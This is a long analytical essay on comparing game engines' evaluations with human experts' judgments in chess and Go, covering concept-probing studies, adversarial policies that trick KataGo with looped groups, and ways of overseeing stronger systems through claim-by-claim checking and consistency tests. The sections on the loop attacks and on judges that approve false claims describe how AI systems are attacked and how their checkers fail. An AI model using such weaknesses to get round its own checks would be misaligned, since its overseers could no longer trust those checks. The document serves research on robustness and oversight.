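In phase 3, the grandmaster found a bishop move that forces a black rook to a passive square, and another that discourages White from advancing a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often through tactical threats, but admit that exactly what the positions have in common is perhaps unclear. Players already call moves that prevent the opponent's plans "prophylactic", so the grandmaster could have found both moves by applying a familiar idea more patiently.

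The score for each concept is also weak evidence because it rests on so few puzzles. Suppose a player learns nothing and has a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle. The chance of solving none of the first four is 0.32, and the chance of solving at least two of the next four is 0.26. Both would happen for about one concept in twelve, so luck alone would produce about one such improvement among 13 concepts.

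### A concept that another grandmaster rejected

In the puzzles for another concept, AlphaZero is behind in material and plays for space instead of winning the material back. In phase 1, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, the pawn advance g4. The grandmaster later commented that White "is not in a hurry" and that Black has no counterplay, which shows a good grasp of the general plan. But the grandmaster also said that a queen move to g2, an important part of AlphaZero's analysis, "didn't occur to me". The puzzle counted as solved although the grandmaster had only part of the idea.

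In phase 3, AlphaZero advances a pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered and rejected this move because Black can reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. In its analysis, AlphaZero allows that reply, evaluates the rook as badly placed on c5, and pushes the pawn twice more to weaken Black's pawns.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn the concept, and suggest that people and AlphaZero give different priorities to material, space and king safety. The grandmaster's reason is a typical partial evaluation. It is correct about what Black gains from the reply, but whether that outweighs White's space depends on the whole position. The grandmaster and AlphaZero agree on which side each factor helps but weigh the factors differently, like the engines in the king-and-bishop example. Showing the grandmaster more lines that AlphaZero rates highly doesn't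 establish which weights are right.

The grandmasters praised many of AlphaZero's ideas, calling them "very interesting" or "something new". But they knew the ideas were AlphaZero's, and its reputation may have made them generous. In a stricter test, the players would rate a mix of AlphaZero's lines and plausible but inferior ones without knowing where each came from.

### Go professionals and the effects of a few stones

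Unlike the two chess studies, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) asked experts about the numbers inside a value function. It studied KataGo, an open-source Go program that has beaten top professionals, and split the output of KataGo's value network into the effects of small groups of stones, which resemble a commentator's local remarks.

They measured White's advantage as v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is White's winning probability. On this scale 0 means even chances and +1 means a 73% chance. They then chose ten stones on a board, five of each colour, and evaluated all 1,024 boards that result from keeping or removing each of the ten while leaving the other stones in place. For two stones a and b, the joint effect is

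I(a, b) = v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither).

Suppose v is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only a, 0.3 with only b and 1.0 with both. The joint effect, which is what the two stones add beyond their separate contributions, is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. The formula for larger groups adds and subtracts in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for effects that need only one stone of a group, such as when either of two stones could save a third.

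A single board still had 100 to 250 notable effects, too many for anyone to study, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that recur in many of these effects. They gave each group a share of every effect that involves all its stones. For example, if three stones have a joint effect of 0.6 and also belong to a group of four with an effect of −0.4, the three stones get 0.6 plus three quarters of −0.4, or 0.3.

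The team marked 50 such groups with guidance from professional players, who then interpreted examples from four games. Many of the numbers made sense to them. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's value for White, and the players agreed that the stone contributed little. In another, a stone that protected four others had a higher value than one of those four. In a third, the players judged that a white stone was a wasted move because the stones around it already served its purpose, and the network's numbers were consistent with that judgment.

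The players were also confused that overlapping groups of stones could favour opposite sides. In the third game, one group of three stones was worth +1.00 to White, and another, which shared two of those stones, was worth −1.15. Taken alone, the first would raise White's chances from even to 73%, and the second would cut them from even to 24%. In the fourth game, two groups of four with three stones in common were worth +1.34 and −1.71.

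Such conflicts, which Zhou and colleagues present as new insights into Go, could instead be products of the method. Many of the 1,024 boards have far more stones of one colour than the other, which almost never happens in a real game. The team noticed that the network's output levels off on such boards and subtracted a correction, so the effects partly reflect how the network handles positions unlike those it trained on. They also depend on which ten stones the researchers chose, since a group's value includes its share of effects that involve the other stones.

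The agreement is hard to interpret too. The players were co-authors, and the paper doesn't give a tally for all 50 groups. The players also explained numbers they had already seen, which is much easier than predicting them. If they had predicted which of two groups helps White more before seeing the numbers, their accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing would have measured how far their understanding matches the network's.

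### Recognising, learning and validating a concept

Kramnik recognised differences between versions of AlphaZero without having to learn anything from them. In the study by Schut and colleagues, one grandmaster solved a puzzle without fully recognising the idea, and others recognised AlphaZero's move but chose not to play it. A score for recognising what AlphaZero does, learning from it or choosing its moves is therefore a poor substitute for a score on either of the others.

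Learning a concept also doesn't show that it is sound. Suppose AlphaZero overvalued space in a certain type of position. A grandmaster who studied its lines long enough would choose its moves more often, so the phase 3 score would rise while the player's judgment got worse. The student network could acquire the same error, because it was both trained and tested on matching AlphaZero's moves.

To validate a concept as chess knowledge, researchers would need a standard other than AlphaZero's evaluations. They could give new puzzles to players who had studied the concept and to players who had studied unrelated positions, then score both groups' moves with an independent engine. The puzzles would include some in which AlphaZero's preferred idea is wrong, because a player who understood the concept would know when not to apply it.

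Confirming that a discovered concept is part of the value function requires an experiment like the one proposed for king safety. Researchers could amplify the concept's vector and measure v in positions where grandmasters expect the concept to matter and in others where they don't. This would use the players' comments to choose positions without relying on them to decide whether AlphaZero's evaluation is right. In the case of the rejected pawn move to a4, the grandmaster disagrees with that evaluation.

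## When players and engines disagree about a position

When a grandmaster rejects AlphaZero's pawn move to a4, either of them may be wrong about the position. Their evaluations may also measure different things, since players often judge which side is easier to play, while an engine estimates the result of near-perfect play. Or the researcher may have compared the player's comment with the wrong engine output, such as the value head's estimate when the comment describes the end of a long calculation. An average agreement rate counts all these disagreements alike, but the comment is a bad label only when the player is wrong.

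### A strange move and an unfashionable opening

In 2016, AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, placing the new stone diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players had learned that such a move gives the opponent too much territory along the side, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind put the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000.

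AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence that move 37 wasn't the blunder it had seemed, because the move was one of about a hundred that AlphaGo played in the game. The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't show whether the move was good, because it measures how unusual the move was for a human, and a terrible move could be just as unusual. A stronger modern program could measure the commentators' error by comparing the expected result after move 37 with the expected result after the moves they had in mind.

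The evidence on the Berlin defence, an answer to the Ruy Lopez opening, is more systematic. After White's third move, bishop to b5, Black plays a knight to f6 instead of the more traditional pawn to a6. According to McGrath and colleagues, players long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black than the pawn move. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and recorded the policy head's probabilities for Black's reply after a million training steps.

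| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A gap of 92.8% to 2.0% may reflect only a small difference in quality, because the policy head imitates the search, which can concentrate on a move that is only slightly better. The runs split evenly, so they don't show that the Berlin is the better defence. They are evidence against the old verdict because a program this strong would be unlikely to settle on a clearly inferior reply in two runs out of four. Comparing the value head's output after each reply across all four runs would test "slightly worse" more directly.

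Players had already changed their minds about the Berlin Defence by then. Kramnik relied on it at the top level, most famously in his 2000 match against Garry Kasparov, and it became a popular way for Black to equalise. Annotators in 1990 and 2010 could therefore have labelled the same position differently, so a researcher who trains a probe on several decades of comments should record when each was written.

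### Groups that amateurs read correctly

The best-documented case of a network being wrong comes from Go. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. When two opposing groups surround each other, the players may race to fill the liberties of each other's group. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo misjudges these races when its own group forms a large loop.

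Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It got KataGo to build a loop around some of the adversary's stones, then captured the whole loop. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when the game was already lost.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, who don't fall for the trick. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without any computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

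More search helps less than one would expect. KataGo plays well above human strength with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of another 50 with ten million. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two boards that differ by a single stone, one with a complete loop and one with a gap in it. The activations were similar at layer 25, but a few groups differed sharply at layer 26. Something in the network therefore responds to the loop, even though the value is wrong. Amateurs could label whether the loop survives in many such pairs, and a probe could then test whether the network encodes the right answer but doesn't use it in computing the value.

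Ladders show the same gap between encoding and play. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and whether the group escapes can depend on a stone in the far corner. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which beginners learn early. Tomlin and colleagues' probes detected ladders and other simple patterns almost perfectly in the same network, so detecting the shape evidently isn't enough to work out how the chase ends.

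### Defences that new attacks got past

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with loops. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved networks. They also tested their own defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

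| KataGo network | Visits per move | Best new attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Loops added to training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More loops added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

All of these attackers exploit loops, which vary in size and in what they enclose. People find the variations about equally easy to handle. A defence against one version evidently doesn't carry over reliably to another, so the network probably hasn't learned the general rule that an amateur applies.

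The networks' convolutional design was another possible cause. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer and found that loops beat it too. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by combining the two designs. On 24 games from the original adversary, the attack's probability of success was 23.91% against the mixed network and 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. But they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which matters because KataGo's first defence also held the old adversary to no wins, until the adversary was retrained with 8% of the computation spent on the defence and won 92% of its games.

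In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it once misjudged, but that nobody knows how to make networks reliable on them. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but greater average strength alone is no reason to think they are safe from a new attacker.

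### Twenty-nine points ahead and unable to win

Chess has a related problem with fortresses, defensive set-ups that the opponent can't break down however much material it has. In 2017, the Penrose Institute publicised a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose in which Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns. Black leads 33 points to 4 by the usual piece values. Chess programs of the time scored the position as an overwhelming win for Black, but it is a draw.

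White has the king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has the king on a6, the queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. Black's queen, rooks and pawns are blocked by other pieces and have no legal moves. Black's king can't move either, because White's pawn on c6 guards b7, the only empty square next to it. Only the bishops can move, and they always stay on dark squares, so they can't capture White's pawns, which are all on light squares. White can keep moving the king between light squares, where no bishop can check it, without capturing anything. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

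An annotator might write only "Black can't make progress". Search has difficulty confirming this because after 20 or 30 half-moves Black still has the same enormous lead and the draw is still far off. The programs in this case had hand-written evaluations, so it is evidence about material counting and search, not about learned value functions. Learned networks also have trouble with some endgames that tablebases have solved. Husna and Müller's *Analysing KataGo* (2025) cites earlier research that found difficult five-piece chess endings far beyond the ability of the strongest Leela Chess Zero network then available, even with deep search.

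### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

A player who writes "White is easier to play" and an engine that reports 0.00 can both be right. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), Park tested whether positions that an engine evaluates as equal are also equal for people. The study covers 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates within 10 centipawns of equality, and the roughly 16.1 million times Lichess players reached them in October 2025.

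For each position, Park calculated a skew, the average of White's actual score minus the score expected from the players' ratings and the time control. If White is expected to score 52% but scores 57%, the skew is +0.05. The typical size of a skew was only 0.018, about two percentage points, which could easily be noise in a single position. Park therefore split the accounts at random into two groups that never played each other in the data, and checked whether the skews in one group predicted those in the other.

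The skews in one group predicted those in the other, with a slope of 0.69 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.74) after removing the average effect of each opening. If a position favoured White by two points more than its opening's average in one group, it favoured White by about 1.4 points more in the other. The October skews also predicted those from June 2026, including among players who were absent from the October games. In 71 positions, both groups had a skew of at least 0.05 in the same direction. A skew of 0.05 is worth about 50 rating points, and the largest skews were worth 150 or more.

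Players on the disfavoured side also took longer over their next move. In positions with large skews, they took about 4.2 seconds on Park's standardised scale, compared with 2.5 for the favoured side and 3.2 in neutral positions from the same openings. The favoured side's quick replies suggest another explanation, which Park acknowledges. People who choose an opening line may have studied it beforehand, while their opponents have to work it out during the game. Two players who had prepared equally well might find the position equally hard.

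This study shows that a comment about practical chances can be right when the engine reports equality, but it doesn't show how often strong players get it right, because nobody asked the players which side they would rather have. Strong players could be tested by having them choose the easier side in Park's 71 positions without seeing the results. They would be judging the chances of ordinary online players, since three-quarters of the data comes from blitz games and the top rating band starts at 1800. Skews in players below 1500 and above 1800 had a rank correlation of just 0.40, partly because of noise, so anyone commenting on practical chances should specify which players they mean.

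Barthelemy's *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) looks for practical difficulty in the engine's own analysis. It takes the engine's best line for the next eight half-moves and finds the gap Δ, in centipawns, between the best and second-best move at each step. The difficulty of the line is its entropy in bits,

S = Σ log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the smallest difference in quality that a player can readily detect. Barthelemy sets it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If every gap in a line is 10 centipawns, the entropy is 6.9 bits for an intermediate player and 3.6 for an expert. Barthelemy treats anything above 4 bits as hard to handle.

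In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of positions were evaluated within 100 centipawns of equality. The calculated entropy for beginners stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. For experts it was often below 4 bits but peaked sharply in nearly level positions, where an annotator's verdict is also hardest to check.

However, all 100 games were between top players, and beginners appear only in the formula. High entropy also means that the two best moves are close in value, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. When a single surprising move saves the game and every other move loses, the gap in value is so large that the position adds almost nothing to the entropy. This is consistent with Park's results, in which the engine's preference tended to be more concentrated on one move in the 71 positions with large skews than in other positions from the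 same openings. A measure of practical difficulty needs to include both how likely people are to miss a move and how much value they lose by missing it, separately for each side.

Go reviewers may also judge a move by its size rather than by whether it wins, and so criticise a winning move for being too small. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgames with an exact solver, which can identify both the winning moves and those that gain the most locally. In one set of 125 positions, a strong KataGo network with 100 visits per move chose a winning move 97.6% of the time, but a move with the largest local gain only 85% of the time. In a second set of 345 positions, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. A reviewer could fairly have said "there was a bigger move" about roughly a quarter of KataGo's moves in the second set, even though all of them were winning.

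### Comparing a comment with the wrong number

Some disagreements disappear when the researcher compares the player's comment with the right engine output. In the middle of a queen exchange, a player might say "White recaptures and stands equal." This describes the position after the recapture, so it contradicts Stockfish 8's static evaluation function but would agree with its search.

An engine's choice of move also depends on how much it searches. On 22 difficult Go endgames, Husna and Müller found that the strong network alone chose a correct move 58.2% of the time, and 73.6% with 100 visits. Its success then fluctuated as the search grew, and in some positions a longer search replaced a winning move with a losing one. In one of these, KataGo settled on the winning move P9 after about 1,600 visits, but with more search it switched to C5, which loses. Whether a reviewer who recommended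 P9 agreed with KataGo would therefore depend on the number of visits.

To separate these cases, a dataset must record the network, the number of visits and the rules in force along with the engine's evaluation. For comments about plans or combinations, it also needs the value at the end of the line the player had in mind.

### Settling a disputed position

The following steps go from the most conclusive evidence to the least.

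1. Turn the remark into a claim that could be false. "White's attack is dangerous" might become "if Black plays anything other than the knight move, White wins at least a rook". If the player meant that people usually lose such positions, the evidence has to come from human games.
2. Check whether the rules or an exact method can decide it. Tablebases cover chess positions with few pieces, and solvers cover some Go fights and endgames.
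3. Search deeper, from the position itself and from the end of the player's line. Record how the evaluation changes, since a number that is still moving hasn't settled anything.
4. Ask an engine with different training and a different design. This is harder than it sounds. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six programs that fall for loops: KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Agreement between all six would have been worthless on exactly this question.
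5. Play the position out, with the strongest available defence against the claim. If one engine plays both sides, it may make the same mistake for both, and the result will seem to confirm its evaluation.

One of Husna and Müller's endgames, problem C.3 from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, shows how much the second step can matter. White is to move. Suppose a reviewer writes that "K1 is the biggest move". The checkable version of this claim is "with perfect play, White wins after K1 and loses after every other move".

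An exact solver can decide that claim. It first identifies stones and territory that are already safe, which divide the rest of the board into independent areas. It then calculates the exact value of each area and uses these values to find the best move on the whole board. Local judgments can be combined to judge the whole position here, unlike in the king-and-bishop example, because they are exact and the areas don't affect each other. The solver works on a version of the problem with clearer boundaries and the same local values. K1 is the only winning move, and White wins by half a point.

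Without the solver, more search would have supported the wrong conclusion. In different searches KataGo chose J13, E5 and F11, all of which lose. After 25,600 visits, it was searching F11 almost exclusively. Its estimate of White's winning chance stayed below 40% for every move, including K1, for which the correct figure is 100%. Husna and Müller continued some searches past 200,000 visits, and KataGo still didn't find K1.

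Playing out C.3 could also mislead if KataGo took White's side after K1, because it might lose through a later error and make K1 look bad. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept a theoretical win against the solver in only 90.8% of games from one set of endgames. In a fair test, the solver would play White after K1, then Black after F11, and should win both times.

### When a local judgment should outweigh a confident number

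Suppose KataGo gives Black a 99% chance of winning, but an amateur says that Black's largest group is dead, which would lose the game. Whether to believe the amateur depends on how often each is wrong in positions of this kind. Suppose also that, in ordinary positions where KataGo's estimate is this high, the largest group is dead in 1 of every 500, and that the amateur spots 95% of dead groups but mistakes 2% of living groups for dead ones. Out of 500,000 such positions, the amateur would be right about 950 dead groups and wrong about 9,980 living ones, so less than 9% of the amateur's objections would be correct.

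In positions with large loops, KataGo might be wrong half the time. In a thousand such positions, the same amateur would then correctly call 475 groups dead and wrongly call 10 living groups dead, so the objection would be correct 98% of the time. These rates are invented, but the contrast shows why it can make sense to overrule a person in one position and follow the same person in another. An engine's average accuracy is also no guide when its opponent steers towards positions it misjudges.

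If a player can prove a claim about a position, the error rates no longer matter. The basic example is a group with two eyes, meaning two separate spaces that the group completely encloses. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but filling the last empty point of one is suicide while the other still has an empty point. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) proves a precise version of this for eyes that meet certain conditions, under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier whole-board position. If a player can show that a group meets those conditions, no winning percentage from an engine is evidence that the opponent can capture it.

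People can misjudge a position even when the rules decide the question, so their judgment should not always prevail over an engine's. For example, people often call the two-headed dragon dead when they first meet it. The dragon is a looped group with what look like two false eyes. A false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill. Players usually identify one by checking the four points diagonally next to the eye. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is probably false. In Go Magic's interview, Wu explains that this test fails for the dragon, whose two eyes are real because the group connects around the loop.

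The confident local judgment that the dragon is dead is wrong under the rules, and a player who had to write out the capture would find that no sequence works. A player's judgment should therefore outweigh the engine's evaluation only when it comes with a demonstration, such as a line that captures the group against every reply. Without one, the player's confidence may rest on a rule of thumb that fails in the same rare shapes as the network's does.

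Whether a local reading is correct can depend on the rest of the board. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers gets KataGo to give away two stones where it would normally recapture one. The recapture would recreate an earlier whole-board position, so the repetition rule forbids it, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. A commentator who looked only at that corner could call the group dead and be right under one set of rules or move history but wrong under another. The claim to check therefore has to include the rules and the history of the game.

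## Can partial judgments oversee a stronger machine's evaluations?

A strong player can often prove that a check forces the king to g1, but can almost never prove that a quiet position is worth 0.6 pawns. Oversight by parts tries to use small proofs like the first to verify a whole evaluation. Someone splits the evaluation into claims, people or tools test each claim, and the overseer accepts the evaluation if the claims hold. AI researchers have proposed a similar method for training, called iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question.

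Suppose an engine gives White +0.6, and a commentary program explains that Black can't castle, that no pawn can drive White's knight from d5, and that Black's extra pawn is weak. An overseer who accepts the verdict because these claims are true is relying on four assumptions:

- People or tools can check every claim.
- The checks are accurate, above all when they approve a claim.
- The claims cover whatever decides the position.
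- True claims of this kind add up to a true verdict.

The assumption that partial judgments add up to an overall evaluation does not always hold, because the two engines in the king-and-bishop example were consistent with every remark and still favoured opposite sides. It could still hold in most real positions, and research on chess commentary gives some idea of how well each assumption holds.

### Checking commentary claim by claim

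Hebbar and colleagues automated the splitting and checking in ACT-Eval, a system that tests commentary written by language models. Another language model, GPT-5.4, acts as the judge, splitting each comment into claims and each claim into sub-claims, then checking them with more than 15 chess tools. A claim counts as correct only if all its sub-claims are. One comment said that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The tools confirmed only the centralising, because the queen didn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

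Of the 325 test items, 75 come from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess* and 50 from annotated games from the 2026 Candidates tournaments. The other 200 use 100 positions in which strong amateurs tend to go wrong, each appearing once with the engine's best move and once with a likely human mistake. Six language models commented on the moves, four of them both with and without the tools.

| Commentary model | Sub-claims wrong, without tools | Sub-claims wrong, with tools | Expert remarks covered, without tools | Expert remarks covered, with tools |
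|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

Tools reduced the errors of every model that had them, but no model covered more than 58.3% of the experts' remarks. Gemini's coverage fell with tools because, on 25 of the 125 positions with expert notes, it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing. On the other 100, it covered 60.3% of the remarks.

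Taking the best comment on each position would have covered 83.1% of the experts' ideas, but picking that comment requires the expert's notes. Coverage also understates the models' knowledge, since a comment that follows a different sound line gets no credit. The judge was also stricter than two human players on 25 comments, finding 33% of the expert remarks while they found 41% and 47%.

### When a check approves a claim

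Four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 checked 50 of the judge's rulings and agreed with 69 to 83% of them. Agreement was 83 to 94% on the 35 claims the judge had rejected but only 14 to 57% on the 15 it had approved. There were few approved claims, and Hebbar and colleagues counted a player's "mostly correct" as "incorrect", which lowers agreement on those claims. Even so, the judge's rejections were much more trustworthy than its approvals, and oversight by parts depends on the approvals.

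On 29 claims that all four players had confidently called wrong, the judge missed 21% of the errors. GPT-5.4 missed 48% when it judged the same claims without tools. Suppose a verdict rests on five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, so all five are true 59% of the time. If a checker misses 21% of false claims and never rejects a true one, all five claims are true in 89% of the verdicts that pass. If the checker misses 48%, that falls to 77%. Splitting the verdict into more claims can make a passed verdict less reliable. With twenty such claims, even the better checker leaves a 37% chance that at least one is false.

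The tools gave correct output, but the judge made mistakes in how it used them. According to one comment, after Black's knight goes to c6, White can't prevent it from reaching b4. The judge tried several White replies and found that the knight could still go to b4, but it mistook this support for the claim as evidence against it. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looked at the pawn move that would stop the knight and found that it badly weakened White's position, so the claim was right as players would understand it.

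### Who checks the engine?

Hebbar and colleagues also compared each comment's assessment of the move with Stockfish's. Of 265 moves, 41 were clearly bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which only five were bad, about as many as a random selection of 39 would include. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. Hebbar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's use of the engine's evidence, not to better chess judgment.

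ACT-Eval can therefore oversee a language model, but not Stockfish. When a comment says that a line wins material, the judge checks the claim with Stockfish, so a comment that repeats one of Stockfish's errors will pass. Claims about legal moves and attacked squares avoid this problem because they can be checked against the rules, while claims about initiative or coordination avoid it only because Hebbar and colleagues leave them out of the accuracy score. ACT-Eval uses strong players' remarks to measure how much a comment covers, but not whether it is true.

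The comparison of verdicts leaves out another 60 of the 325 moves. Each of these cost the player 10 to 20 percentage points of winning chances, which Lichess labels an "inaccuracy". Hebbar and colleagues explain that annotators routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons, so including them "would measure agreement with a cutoff". Leaving them out makes sense for grading commentary, but it means the near-perfect score with tools applies only to the easy cases. A person who already has an engine needs little help with blunders, and the value of a second opinion lies mostly in close decisions like the ones left out.

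### True remarks that miss the point

A comment can consist of true claims and reach the right verdict without explaining it. In the position where Black's queen check on h4 wins White's queen, one model's comment praised the check because the queen targets h2, the rook controls the g-file and Black has a winning attack. Hebbar and colleagues judged each claim defensible and the verdict correct, but the comment omits the capture on g2 that wins the queen. The remarks about h2 and the g-file would be just as true if White's queen stood somewhere safe, so an overseer who checked them and then accepted the verdict would have been right by luck.

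Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to find the relevant remarks about a move by measuring what it changes inside a chess network. They scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8's hand-written concepts, such as king safety and passed pawns. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to separate the highest-scoring 5% of positions from the lowest-scoring 5%, using activations from the last layer before the heads of a Leela network. To comment on a move, they compared the probes' outputs before and after it and told the language model GPT-4o which concepts had changed most.

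Five players, all rated above 1500 on Chess.com, evaluated comments on 50 moves and recorded what was wrong with each comment. A comment could have several kinds of error.

| Share of comments with the error | GPT-4o alone | With engine analysis | With engine analysis and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves or missing pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Wrong about tactics or immediate gains | 46% | 40% | 26% |
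| Wrong about long-term advantages | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong evaluation of the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

This is the most direct evidence on whether better partial judgments produce a better overall evaluation. When given the concepts, GPT-4o made far fewer errors about pieces and tactics, but its overall evaluation was wrong about as often as before. Fifty moves are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and the raters may have misjudged some positions. Still, about 30% of the evaluations were wrong even though GPT-4o was given the engine's analysis.

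The probes also select remarks by what changed, which may not be what the engine's evaluation depends on. If a move opens a file and wins a bishop, the output of the probe for rooks may change more than that of the probe for material. Kim and colleagues report an average probe accuracy of 91%, but they tested the probes on the same kind of extreme positions they trained them on, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary positions. They argue that concepts taken from a network can capture knowledge that people lack. Their method is poorly suited to finding such knowledge because they trained every probe on a concept that a programmer had already written down.

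A true partial judgment can still help someone looking for a move. On positions with a checkmate in one, GPT-4o found the mate 56.4% of the time. When Kim and colleagues told it only that a mate existed, it found the mate 73.6% of the time. The hint gave GPT-4o something definite to look for, and a candidate mate is easy to verify. A player told that "White has more space" has no similar way to check a candidate move.

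### A more lenient judge

Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, GCC-Eval. It gives a language model the engine's evaluation and has it score a comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Its scores correlated with the players' ratings at 0.40 for relevance and 0.56 for completeness, far higher than the correlations for measures that count shared words.

Hebbar and colleagues ran GCC-Eval on 1,948 comments. ACT-Eval had marked at least half of the sub-claims false in 451 of these, yet GCC-Eval gave 33.5% of the 451 a relevance score of 4 or more. For GPT-5.4 without tools, 96.9% of the mostly false comments got a high relevance score, the same share as for all its comments.

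GCC-Eval doesn't score correctness, so some of this leniency comes from using it for a job it wasn't designed to do. A false claim about the right bishop is still relevant, but the relevance score wouldn't help an overseer decide which of GPT-5.4's comments to believe.

People can judge fairly reliably whether a claim is true, but less reliably whether it is relevant, so replacing the automatic judge with people would help more with correctness than with relevance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the five players' agreement was 0.54 for correctness and 0.24 for relevance. Press and Golubev's masters also often disagreed about which of two explanations was better.

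### Finding errors without knowing the right value

An overseer can avoid the problem of adding up claims by checking how two whole evaluations relate. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela Chess Zero with four rules that a beginner can understand:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should not change it much either.
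- Swapping the two sides' positions should leave the evaluation for the player to move the same.
- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should change nothing.

Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The differences below are on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Boards tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
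|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 is about 120 positions. In one of these, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%, because White could force checkmate. The rotation figures are weaker evidence than the other rows of how often Leela errs in practice, because they come from random boards without pawns, which seldom occur in real games, and each is the largest difference among eight versions of a board.

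Fluri and colleagues also found failures in Stockfish, whether it used its neural or its hand-written evaluation. Searching eight times as many positions reduced Leela's failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that evolved boards to expose inconsistencies found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

These checks don't require judging who stands better, so the overseer's chess strength hardly matters. But they give little information, because a failure doesn't show which evaluation is wrong. To find out, the overseer needs a deeper search or another engine. The checks also miss errors that don't break the rules they test. For example, a Go program that misjudges looped groups will probably misjudge the mirror image of the position in the same way.

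Strong players could supply more specific rules, for example that moving an idle knight next to an attacked king should usually help the defender. Such rules have exceptions, so a violation would only be a reason to look at the position again. Fluri and colleagues think that looser rules of this kind, with people checking each violation, may become necessary as systems improve and clear contradictions become rarer.

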